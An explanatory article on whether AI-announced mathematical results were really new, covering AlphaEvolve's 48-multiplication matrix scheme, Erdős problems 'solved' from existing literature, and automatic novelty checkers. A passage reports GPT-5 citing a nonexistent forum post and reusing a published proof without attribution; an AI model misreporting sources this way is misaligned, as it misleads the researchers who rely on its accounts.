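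The white paper is less precise in one place, where it describes finding a rank below 49 as a problem that had been open for 56 years in every number system of "characteristic 0", a group that includes the fractions, the real numbers and the complex numbers. Within about a week, a user objected in a post on MaplePrimes, a forum for the algebra program Maple, that this would mislead readers into thinking nobody could multiply 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues do mention in a footnote that such methods exist but can't be applied recursively. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, noticed that many write-ups focused on the comparison between 48 multiplications and Strassen's 49. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he doubted that the result had much practical or theoretical value.

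AlphaEvolve found the 48 products by rewriting a standard numerical search program that Novikov and colleagues gave it. The program starts with random coefficients for a fixed number of products and adjusts them step by step until the products combine to give the right answer. The evaluator ran each rewritten version on a range of matrix sizes from several random starting points. The score combined the lowest number of multiplications reached with the share of starting points that reached it. Before checking a result, the evaluator rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number, so that an approximate answer would not count as exact.

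The white paper prints one series of 15 such changes. They add random noise to the coefficients, penalise values that are far from whole or half numbers, and gently pull back values that grow too large. Novikov and colleagues count several original ideas among them, though noise and penalties are common in numerical optimisation and the language model could well have learned about them in training. But the model almost certainly didn't recall the 48-product method itself, whatever its training data contained. The method's coefficients came out of a numerical search that began with random values, and none of the printed changes contains anything like a finished list of products.

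Novikov and colleagues also reported improvements for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes. For example, the number of scalar multiplications used to multiply a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix fell from 66 to 63. For pairs of 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the best known counts, 23 and 93 respectively.

### Older methods with fewer than 49 multiplications

Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968, a year before Strassen's, that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. It rests on this identity:

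a1·b1 + a2·b2 = (a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) − a1·a2 − b1·b2

With a1 = 1, a2 = 2, b1 = 3 and b2 = 4, the left side is 3 + 8 = 11 and the right side is 25 − 2 − 12 = 11. The right side has three multiplications instead of two, but two of them can be reused. Since a1·a2 depends only on the row of A, and b1·b2 only on the column of B, you compute each of them once and use it for every number in the corresponding row or column of the result. By the count in the MaplePrimes post, four rows with two pairs each take 8 multiplications, four columns take another 8, and the 16 numbers of the result take two each, or 32, for a total of 48.

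Multiplying out (a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) shows why the method fails on blocks. One of the terms is b2·a2, while the left side has a2·b2, and these are equal for numbers but usually different for matrices. A program that works with blocks could still switch to Winograd's method once the blocks have shrunk to 4×4 grids of numbers. This would save a few percent, but the exponent would stay the same because it depends on all the earlier steps.

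Abraham Waksman improved the idea in 1970, reducing the count to 46 multiplications as long as division by 2 is possible. Rosowski later removed the need for division. So a better method than AlphaEvolve's has existed since 1970 for anyone who only wants to multiply two 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with as few multiplications as possible.

DeepMind had also beaten Strassen's 49 before. In October 2022, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues) presented a system that searches for such methods by playing a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that records how far the current method is from being correct. Each move adds one multiplication to the method and changes the array, and the player wins when every entry is zero. AlphaTensor started with no knowledge of existing methods and rediscovered Strassen's. To multiply a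 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix, it needed 76 multiplications, where people had needed 80.

For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2. The only numbers there are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so any term that appears twice cancels. A method can therefore leave an extra term like 2·a12·b31 and still be correct, whereas with ordinary numbers that term would make the answer wrong. Fawzi and colleagues correctly announced this as the first improvement on Strassen's two-level method "in a finite field" in 50 years. DeepMind has thus twice announced a first improvement on the 49 multiplications of Strassen's method, each time for different number systems. AlphaEvolve's method can't replace AlphaTensor's modulo 2, because it uses the fraction 1/2, and in that arithmetic no number gives 1 when doubled.

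| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | What it assumes | Works on blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | nothing | yes |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | order of factors doesn't matter | no |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | nothing | yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | order doesn't matter, division by 2 | no |
| Rosowski | 46 | order doesn't matter | no |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | arithmetic modulo 2 | yes, if all entries are modulo 2 |
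| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | complex numbers, division by 2 | yes |
| Dumas and colleagues | 48 | division by 2 | yes |

The table's earlier methods that use fewer than 49 multiplications either can't be used on blocks or work only in arithmetic modulo 2. None of them refutes the claim as DeepMind's abstract states it.

### Does a complex multiplication count as one?

Davis's main objection was that AlphaEvolve's method requires calculating with complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, as most do in practice. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. The product of a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, which takes four ordinary multiplications. A well-known trick reduces this to three, because ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, and the program needs ac and bd anyway. Davis calculated that the method therefore takes between 50 ordinary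 multiplications for real matrices, if just one of its 48 multiplications is complex, and 144, if all of them are, which is more than 49 in either case.

Davis was clearly right about a single pair of real 4×4 matrices. The lower exponent still holds for large matrices, since a factor of three at the end doesn't change how fast the count grows with n. But 48^k and 49^k grow at such similar rates that only enormous matrices make up for that factor. In Davis's worst case, 3 × 48^k first falls below 49^k at k = 54, for a matrix with about 3 × 10³² rows.

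Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic, three French specialists in computer algebra, answered the objection within the year. They converted AlphaEvolve's method into one that still uses 48 multiplications but has only rational coefficients (ordinary fractions). It works in any number system that allows division by 2. They did the same for the 63-multiplication method for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix. The white paper's sentence about "characteristic 0" was broader than AlphaEvolve's result, which was a method for complex numbers, and the rational version also fills that gap.

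Davis's doubts about practical value have held up better. According to a MaplePrimes post, AlphaEvolve's method used 1,264 additions before any simplification, against 318 for Strassen's applied twice, which careful programming can reduce to 132. Others have since cut the overhead considerably. University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in an online catalogue of the best known methods for each size, lists the most efficient current variant at about 7.375 × n^2.7925 operations, including additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) puts Winograd's version of Strassen's method at 6 × n^2.8074. By these two figures, the newer method needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows. Fewer operations also don't guarantee a shorter running time. The MaplePrimes post says that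 Maple generally uses the school method, which is usually the fastest when memory access is optimised.

### How to recognise an old scheme in disguise

A scheme is a list of products like Strassen's, together with the instructions for combining them. Two schemes can look different and still be the same one written in other coordinates. Dumas and colleagues used this to remove the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's scheme.

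Take any three matrices U, V and W that have inverses, and multiply

(U⁻¹ A V) × (V⁻¹ B W)

instead of A × B. V and V⁻¹ cancel in the middle, and the result is U⁻¹(AB)W. Multiplying by U on the left and by W⁻¹ on the right brings back AB. The entries of U, V and W are fixed constants, so these extra steps only rescale and add up entries of A, B and the result, and they don't count as multiplications in the sense that matters here. If you use a scheme with 48 products for the middle step and write everything out in terms of the original entries, you get a second scheme with 48 products for AB. Its coefficients can look nothing like those of the first.

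Dumas and colleagues show how this works on Strassen's scheme. They leave V and W out and choose a U that keeps the first row of a matrix and multiplies the second by i. The fifth product, (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22), becomes

(a11 − i·a22)(b11 + b22)

and the third, (a21 + a22)·b11, becomes (−i·a21 − i·a22)·b11. Someone who met the complete list for the first time could easily take it for a new scheme that needs complex numbers. It is Strassen's from 1969. For the 2×2 case, a theorem excludes every other possibility: any scheme with seven multiplications is Strassen's after a change of basis (the technical name for such a change of coordinates). Nobody can ever discover a new one in this sense.

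The complex numbers in AlphaEvolve's scheme came only from the choice of coordinates. Dumas and colleagues found a change of basis that removes them.

To show that two schemes are really different, one needs a property that no change of basis can alter. The number of products is one such property. Another comes from the coefficients in each product. The coefficients of the a's form a small matrix, with rows 1 0 and 0 1 for a11 + a22, and rows 1 1 and 0 0 for a11 + a12. The rank of this matrix (not to be confused with the rank of matrix multiplication) is its number of linearly independent rows, so it is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Multiplying by matrices that have inverses never changes it. The b's in each product also have a coefficient matrix, and a third matrix records which entries of the result the product contributes to, so each product has three ranks. In Strassen's scheme,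 the product p5 has ranks 2, 2, 2, and the other six have 1, 1, 1. The version with the i's has the same ranks, since a change of basis can't alter them.

Applying Strassen's scheme twice multiplies the ranks of the outer and inner products. The following comparison uses the resulting rank and the Lille catalogue's entry for AlphaEvolve's scheme.

| Ranks of the three coefficient matrices | Strassen applied twice | AlphaEvolve |
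|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 1 product | none |
| 2, 2, 2 | 12 products | 16 products |
| 1, 1, 1 | 36 products | 32 products |
| Total | 49 | 48 |

Here the totals alone would settle the question. The ranks are useful when two schemes have the same number of products. If their lists of ranks differ, no change of basis connects them. Schemes with matching lists may still be different, so specialists also compare other properties, such as symmetries. A symmetry is a change of basis that only reorders a scheme's products. The catalogue records 64 symmetries for AlphaEvolve's scheme. For most schemes, though, nobody has proved that all the symmetries have been found, so a difference in the recorded numbers is weaker evidence than a difference in ranks.

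Schemes that are the same in this sense can still differ in use. In a second paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) searched through the disguises of their own rational scheme for one with smaller rounding errors. These errors arise because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and they grow with the size n of the matrices. The bound on the error grows like n^2.335 for the new variant, compared with n^2.628 for the earlier scheme. The variant needs more operations, 9.875 × n^2.7925 instead of about 8.19 × n^2.7925. It is new as a program and has a practical advantage, but Dumas and colleagues don't present it as a new scheme and state that it belongs to the same family of disguises as the earlier one.

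### An earlier scheme with 48 products

Both papers by Dumas and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with the 48-product scheme for complex matrices, but add in a footnote that someone had already announced a similar result. The second paper also cites a proof that this earlier scheme can't be written without complex numbers.

A change of basis turns AlphaEvolve's scheme into a rational one, but the proof shows that no change of basis can do this for the earlier scheme. If the earlier scheme could be turned into AlphaEvolve's by a change of basis, a second change would make it rational, which is impossible. AlphaEvolve's scheme is therefore new relative to the earlier one.

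Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve is the first method to find a rank-48 algorithm for complex 4×4 matrices. If the earlier scheme is correct, that claim is wrong, and so is the statement that nobody had improved on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also credits AlphaEvolve with the first such scheme in *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, part of its collection of unsolved problems. The footnotes are better evidence. Sedoglavic keeps the Lille catalogue and follows such announcements closely, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a scheme needs complex numbers without having its coefficients. But "announced" and "similar" are cautious words, and the catalogue's comments on the 48-product scheme mention only AlphaEvolve and the later variants. It seems likely that somebody had reached 48 over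 the complex numbers before AlphaEvolve, and that almost nobody had noticed.

Dumas and colleagues could not have derived their rational scheme from the earlier one, so AlphaEvolve's scheme contributed something the earlier one couldn't, even if the number of products was already known. There is also some evidence that AlphaEvolve's scheme was hard to reach by small changes. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) examines a family of 48-product schemes, with one free parameter, that Li, Wang and Hu derived from it. A popular way to search for schemes is by flips, which rewrite two products that share a factor. No two products in these schemes share a factor, so no flip leads to one of them from another 48-product scheme. The paper also proves that any other 48-product scheme differs from a given member of the family in at least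 four products, apart from trivial rewriting.

It is still unknown whether 47 multiplications are enough outside arithmetic modulo 2. Epoch AI lists this as an unsolved problem and thinks 48 is probably not the minimum.

### The exponent record of August 2026

An exponent of 2.792 was far from the record. Mathematicians write ω for the lowest exponent that methods can reach or come arbitrarily close to, and by 2025 the known upper limit on ω was 2.371339. For 40 years, every improvement in that limit relied on a technique called the laser method, which proves that fast algorithms exist for enormous matrices but doesn't produce one that anybody could use.

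In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the upper limit on ω to 2.371177. The laser method starts from one efficient identity, takes very large powers of it, and splits the result into smaller pieces. A theorem from the previous record paper guarantees that every permissible choice of proportions for the split gives a valid upper limit on ω, so the remaining task is to find one that gives a low limit. The earlier team had split the pieces through three levels, with about 25,000 adjustable numbers. Dupont and colleagues reformulated the problem to handle four levels and about 7 million numbers, and wrote a new search program that runs on many processors at once. They then used AlphaEvolve to improve this program.

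They report that their own program lowered the limit by about 0.000097 and that AlphaEvolve's changes brought the total reduction to about 0.000162, so AlphaEvolve accounts for roughly 40 percent of the improvement. The laser method, the theorem and the reformulation were all human work. By the distinctions used for AlphaDev's code, this was a new result obtained with an existing mathematical method, and here the paper's title and abstract state that.

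This claim was also much easier to check against prior work than the claim about 48 multiplications. Papers on ω list the successive records to six decimal places. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who had set some of those records, were among the authors and would have known if someone had already reached 2.371177. Dupont and colleagues also rigorously certified the final numbers, because a rounding error in a search over 7 million values could otherwise look like an improvement of this size.

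The record lasted only weeks. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the limit by another 0.000018, to 2.37115924. The same month, OpenAI published a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for complex matrices, a far larger improvement than all those since 1990 combined. The proof starts from identities for multiplying polynomials instead of the laser method's usual starting point, and it shows that suitable algorithms exist without constructing them. On 30 October, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave a self-contained proof of the same limit that does construct the algorithm and needs only whole-number arithmetic. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning it is fast only on inputs too large ever to occur.

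In late November OpenAI went further and claimed that no algorithm can beat an exponent of 9/4, which would make ω exactly 2.25. An unnamed internal model wrote the proof. The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that the computer-checked version covers only calculations without division, a narrower statement than the paper's, and that nobody had announced an independent review. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, mentions an incompatible claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the best exponent is 2. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* wrongly attributes the bound of 2.371177 to OpenAI's October work; it was the August record of Dupont and colleagues.

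## Why did problems announced as solved in 2025 turn out to be solved already?

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved mathematical problems, but all ten turned out to have published solutions already. The announcement relied on a website that called the problems open, which meant only that the site's owner knew of no solution. Anyone can check a claimed record for ω against a short list of earlier records, but most open problems have no such list.

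The problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left thousands of questions scattered across papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he put the list online for his own convenience and thought maybe nobody else would use it. By the end of October 2025, the site had 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked open.

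### The October 2025 announcement

Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reports that it began one evening when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site and came to problem 339, which looked too easy to still be open. In the past he would have searched Google until he found a reference, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which named a paper containing the solution.

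Sawhney contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and together they gave GPT-5 every problem marked open. They knew from the start that they were running a literature search. Each prompt contained a link to the problem or a screenshot of it, with an instruction to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the label. Scripts sent many of these prompts in parallel, and GPT-5 also filtered the answers.

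The first public statement was accurate. Around 11 October, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then posted about ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others. After that, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes all three posts.

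Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He said GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems, which he personally had not known about. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post. Bubeck, who had also posted about the ten problems, deleted his too and said that people had misunderstood him. In a longer explanation, which the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes in part in *Erdosgate*, Bubeck wrote that he had been excited about GPT-5 as a way to navigate existing knowledge and had meant the word "solved" in his first post as a joke.

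Marcus didn't believe him. The first post does support Bubeck, because it explains the joke in the same sentence. But The Decoder points out that he later used the phrase "found solutions" although he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. That phrase can mean working out a solution or coming across one in a journal, and most readers assumed the first. Weil's post was worse, because it called the problems "previously unsolved", which was unambiguously false. He seems to have taken "listed as open" to mean that the problems were still open.

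### Where the solutions had been

That November, OpenAI researchers and outside scientists published *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies that includes Sawhney and Sellke's own account. They write that "open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. Several of their examples show why such a search fails.

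Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper by Erdős and Graham that poses many problems. Roughly 700 later works cite the paper, and a citation alone doesn't show which problem the later work is about. GPT-5 Pro found the right work on its first attempt.

Pommerenke solved problem 1043 in 1961 in a brief comment between two theorems, and the review of his paper in a standard reference database did not mention it. The problem concerns a polynomial f with leading coefficient 1 and the region of the complex plane where |f(z)| ≤ 1. Erdős and two co-authors asked in 1958 whether this region always casts a shadow of length at most 2 on some straight line. For f(z) = z, the region is a disc of radius 1, and every shadow has length exactly 2. Pommerenke showed that the answer is no by giving a region whose shadows are all longer than 2.386. Most of the work behind his comment was in his earlier paper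 in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained to Sawhney and Sellke.

Problem 515 had already been solved in different vocabulary. Given a function f that is smooth on the whole complex plane and not a polynomial, it asks for a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper studies integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function. If F = λ·log|f|, which is subharmonic, then e^(−F) is |f|^(−λ), and the answer follows. The paper doesn't mention Erdős or his problem, and a search for the problem's integral would not have found it because the paper writes the integral differently.

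GPT-5 found partial progress on problem 750 in the literature, but the last step was missing. The problem asks for a certain kind of infinite network in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links among them. A 1982 paper constructs networks in which nearly all of any m points can be split into two groups with links only between the groups. The larger group then has at least nearly m/2 points and no links inside it. This last step is easy, but GPT-5 made it unprompted, which an ordinary search engine could not have done.

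Even a mathematician who proves a result can forget about it. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians launched First Proof, a test of AI systems on problems whose proofs they had not yet published. Howlett reports that Martin Hairer, who contributed one of the problems, had forgotten about a partial proof on his website, and an archived copy was soon found.

People had been recovering forgotten solutions before GPT-5 did. Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of those solutions were years old. The October search also led to one piece of new mathematics. GPT-5 produced an idea for problem 848 that led to a solution when combined with suggestions from three commenters on the site, but this got much less attention than the ten old papers.

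### A better step size for gradient descent

Two months before the Erdős posts, Bubeck had tried GPT-5 Pro on a question about an algorithm. Gradient descent looks for the lowest point of a function f by repeatedly moving downhill. In one dimension each step is

x_new = x_old − η · f′(x_old)

where f′ is the slope and η the step size. Let f be bowl-shaped (convex), and let L be the fastest rate at which its slope can change. Textbooks show that the value of f then keeps falling as long as η is below 2/L. Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025), in *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, asked when the drops also keep shrinking, so that no step lowers the value by more than the step before it. This matters to a user who stops when progress slows down, because a large drop might still be to come.

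In their counterexample, f(t) is t²/2 up to t = 1 and the straight line t − 1/2 beyond that, so L = 1, and the starting point is t = −1.8. With η = 1.5, the value falls from 1.62 to 0.41 to 0.10, so the second drop is smaller than the first. With η = 1.9, it falls from 1.62 to 1.12 to 0.04, so the second drop (1.08) is larger than the first (0.50).

The first version of the paper proved that the drops keep shrinking for step sizes up to 1/L and can grow for step sizes above 1.75/L, but it left the range between open. On 20 August Bubeck gave that version to GPT-5 Pro and asked it to improve the condition on step size. After 17 and a half minutes it returned a correct proof for a larger range. But Barzilai and colleagues had already published a second version that settled the whole range.

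| Source | Drops keep shrinking up to |
|---|---|
| First version of the paper | 1/L |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1.5/L |
| Second version of the paper | 1.75/L, the best possible |

The bound of 1.5/L was therefore weaker than what was already known. Bubeck's defence is that the proof differs from the one in the second version, and the two are indeed easy to tell apart. GPT-5's proof compares each point only with the next one and arrives at

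first drop − second drop ≥ (3/(2L) − η) · (change in slope)²

which can't be negative while η is at most 1.5/L. The published proof also compares the first point with the third. It multiplies three inequalities by 3/2, 1/2 and 1/2, adds them up, and gets

first drop − second drop ≥ (7/(8L) − η/2) · (change in slope)² + another square

which can't be negative while η is at most 1.75/L. If GPT-5 had recalled the second version, it would probably have given the better bound. Bubeck also read the record of its reasoning to make sure that it had not searched the web, and he says that the paper was too recent to be in the training data. On this evidence GPT-5 probably worked the proof out, but not from nothing. Bubeck himself calls it a more canonical variant of the proof in the first version, which GPT-5 had in front of it. He thinks that some experts could have done the same in a few hours, and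 most in a few days.

Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered for years how many parity checks, a measure of redundancy, a certain kind of error-correcting code needs for a network of n points. GPT-5 at first kept answering about n, and once cited a forum post that didn't exist as support. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant proof that the code needs at least n/2, rounded down. They then found a construction that needs no more than that, and believed that they and GPT-5 had settled the question. But Noga Alon of Princeton University had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, and GPT-5's proof of the minimum was exactly his. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro about the question, it cited Alon's paper. A model can evidently use a published proof without citing it, even if it cites the paper in another conversation.

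### What people found when they checked

Amateurs and companies then tried newer models on Bloom's list, now hoping for original proofs. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price thought they had one for problem 333. Early on Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first previously unsolved Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the question himself. Barreto wrote that he had now made this mistake twice and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

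Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, had already identified problem 333 as solved. Feng and colleagues ran it in early December on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's site, and published the figures for every stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
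| Correct for some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| New, by the count of February 2026 | 4 |

"Solved" can also mislead when a valid proof addresses the wrong question. Of the 63 valid proofs, only 13 addressed the question Erdős intended. The other 50 addressed a different and often trivial one, because the site or Erdős had left out a condition or because Aletheia had misread a technical term.

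The number of new solutions also kept falling. Feng and colleagues at one time counted nine. After a longer search and advice from outside experts, they reported five in the first public version, in late January. A revision in early February reduced the count to four, with the other nine of the 13 solutions already in the literature. Google DeepMind (2026) also reported four when it summarised the project that month. The team found that searching for earlier solutions was more work than checking the proofs, and they call their count an upper bound on novelty.

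They also suggest why this happens so often. Human mathematicians rarely announce a result that turns out to be in print, partly because they don't bother to announce very easy ones. The problems that AI systems could solve in 2025 were mostly easy for the right expert, and an expert who solves an easy problem in passing may not notice that Erdős ever asked about it. An offhand remark from 1981 answers problem 1089, and the people who made it seem not to have realised this. Marshall Hall disproved the conjecture in problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. A system that solves the easiest problems on the list will therefore solve many that somebody has already solved. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had also found the remaining "new" solutions years ago and never published them. That is impossible to check, and an unpublished solution that left no trace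 would not be prior work, but its plausibility suggests that the problems were not very difficult.

The community register of AI work on Erdős problems is a public page that the mathematician Terence Tao started. *From Solvers to Research* counts the entries up to 30 June 2026, after which the page was no longer kept current. These are the main categories:

| Category | Human involvement | Comparable literature | Problems |
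|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | not significant | none found | 57 |
| AI alongside literature | not significant | found afterwards | 24 |
| AI building on literature | not significant | known beforehand | 37 |
| Human-AI collaboration | significant | varies | 116 |
| Literature search | varies | the object of the search | 77 |

The first two rows allow a rough estimate of how often a result that looked new had a precedent. If no problem appears in both rows, nobody knew of comparable literature for 81 problems at first, and somebody later found some for 24 of them, or about three in ten. The true share could be higher, since an entry moves from the first row to the second whenever an old paper turns up. The estimate is also crude because the page includes partial, unverified and incorrect results, and because "comparable" literature need not contain the whole solution.

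### The first solutions that experts accepted as new

Barreto and Price had more luck in January 2026 with problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. They obtained a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto, who also worked on the DeepMind study, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier ones by Carl Pomerance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as open but minor.

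The method in a later solution seems more likely to be new. Price used a language model to solve a problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. Physics World reports that they had started from probability theory, while the model took a different route that led to a proof of less than a page. In May, Price and Barreto published a paper with Tao and others on problem 1196, which Quanta Magazine counts among the pair's more significant results.

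The strongest case also dates from May 2026. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit on how fast that number grows. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. This time OpenAI published the proof with comments from nine mathematicians. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it.

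An earlier solution is much less likely to exist for this problem than for the ten problems of October 2025. Specialists had studied the question for 80 years and generally believed that Erdős was right, so a published counterexample would have attracted attention. Within days of the announcement, mathematicians used related techniques on other important problems, which suggests that the approach was new to them too. A solution to a famous problem is therefore more likely to be new, but most Erdős problems are not famous.

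By the autumn, there were more claimed results than experts could check in this way. In October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results that it had produced by posing about 4,000 problems to a model. *From Solvers to Research* counts 719 manuscripts in the collection, after OpenAI withdrew three because of an error. Many include computer-checked proofs. Such a check can show that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't include a search for earlier papers. Epoch AI, which has built a benchmark from Erdős problems, notes that it is often unclear how much of an announced solution was already in the literature. Feng and colleagues had only 27 candidates left when their experts began the final checks, but checking whether these were already in the literature and answered the intended question still took longer than any other step.

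## How reliably can a literature search establish that nobody did it before?

A literature search can refute a novelty claim by turning up a single earlier paper, but it can't prove the claim, because it may have missed something. A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence of novelty the more often such searches find prior work when it exists. Researchers have begun to measure this rate for automatic novelty checkers, which are programs that compare a proposed idea with published papers. So far they have tested these checkers on written research ideas, mostly in AI, and not on code.

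### Inside an automatic checker

A typical checker receives a proposal of a few hundred words and judges it as a whole. A language model picks out keywords or writes search queries, and the checker uses these to collect papers from a database such as Semantic Scholar, a free index of scientific literature. It ranks the papers, often by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Finally, a language model compares the proposal with the top-ranked papers and decides whether one of them already contains the idea.

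Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, present a checker called ClaimNov that works differently. A language model first lists what the proposal claims to contribute, and ClaimNov examines each of these claims separately before it reaches a verdict. It sorts the claims into problems, methods, results and resources (such as datasets), and compares each one only with claims of the same kind in earlier papers. A language model rates how fully an earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (completely), and ClaimNov converts a rating r into e = (r − 1)/4. With the matches in order from best to worst, each counts half as much as the one before it:

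coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

The claim's novelty is 1 minus its coverage. In one example, a language model had rewritten a paper on a training method for AI systems to look like an unrelated new proposal. The best three matches for one of the proposal's claims were rated 4, 3 and 3. These alone give a coverage of (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.125)/1.75 = 0.64 and a novelty of 0.36, and weaker matches further down the list raise the novelty to 0.39.

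Three of the proposal's four claims scored 0.38 or 0.39. The fourth, about where to test the method, scored 0.75, and ClaimNov gives problem claims like this one the most weight. The weighted average was 0.52, which made a disguised copy of a published paper appear half new. ClaimNov's verdict comes instead from a stronger language model, which reads all the claims with their matches and decides whether any single paper has the same core problem and core approach. It rejected this proposal and correctly identified the copied paper.

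### A test based on publication dates

To measure a checker's errors, one needs proposals that are known to be old or new, and experts often disagree about that. Liu and colleagues used publication dates instead. They set a cutoff of March 2026 and chose a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ended in January, so that it couldn't recognise later papers from memory. Their 1,060 proposals form four datasets:

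- **400 disguised papers.** A model rewrote 100 papers from after the cutoff in four ways each, from a simple change of voice to a deliberately misleading restructuring. Each proposal came with a pool of up to 20 papers to search. A checker should reject the proposal if the original is in the pool and accept the same proposal if it isn't.
- **400 ideas that researchers later published.** A model generated 3,000 ideas from 30 conference papers. The researchers drew these 400 from ideas for which another model found no contribution in the earlier papers and at least one in papers from after the cutoff. A checker should accept them.
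- **160 papers with one disputed contribution.** These are older conference submissions, rewritten as proposals, for which a reviewer had named earlier work. A checker should find that work, but one known contribution is no reason to reject the whole paper.
- **100 hybrids.** Each combines a later-published idea with a contribution from an existing paper. A checker should accept the proposal and name the paper.

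The main results for the first two datasets are below. Five of the 100 papers dropped out because their pools contained nothing else, which left 380 disguises.

| Checker | Disguised papers caught (of 380) | Same proposals rejected without the original in the pool | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and others | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
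| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| Check in the style of OpenNovelty | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| ARC (word matching) | 85 | 0 | 0% |

Several strict checkers also rejected much of what researchers went on to publish. The filter by Chenglei Si and others, part of a system that generates research ideas, caught every disguised paper. But it rejected almost as many of the same proposals when the original was missing, so its rejections depended little on whether the original was there. ARC's word matching never rejected an idea that was later published, but it caught a disguised paper only when nothing except the voice had changed.

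ClaimNov caught 97 percent of the disguised papers and rejected 1.5 percent of the later-published ideas. CoI-Agent's results are not statistically distinguishable from these after accounting for the many proposals that come from the same few papers. The list of claims seems to help, because when the same judge was given the nearest abstracts instead, it caught slightly more disguised papers but rejected 11.8 percent of the later-published ideas. A stricter rule that rejected a proposal whenever an earlier paper covered a central claim caught every disguised paper but rejected 57 percent of the later-published ideas.

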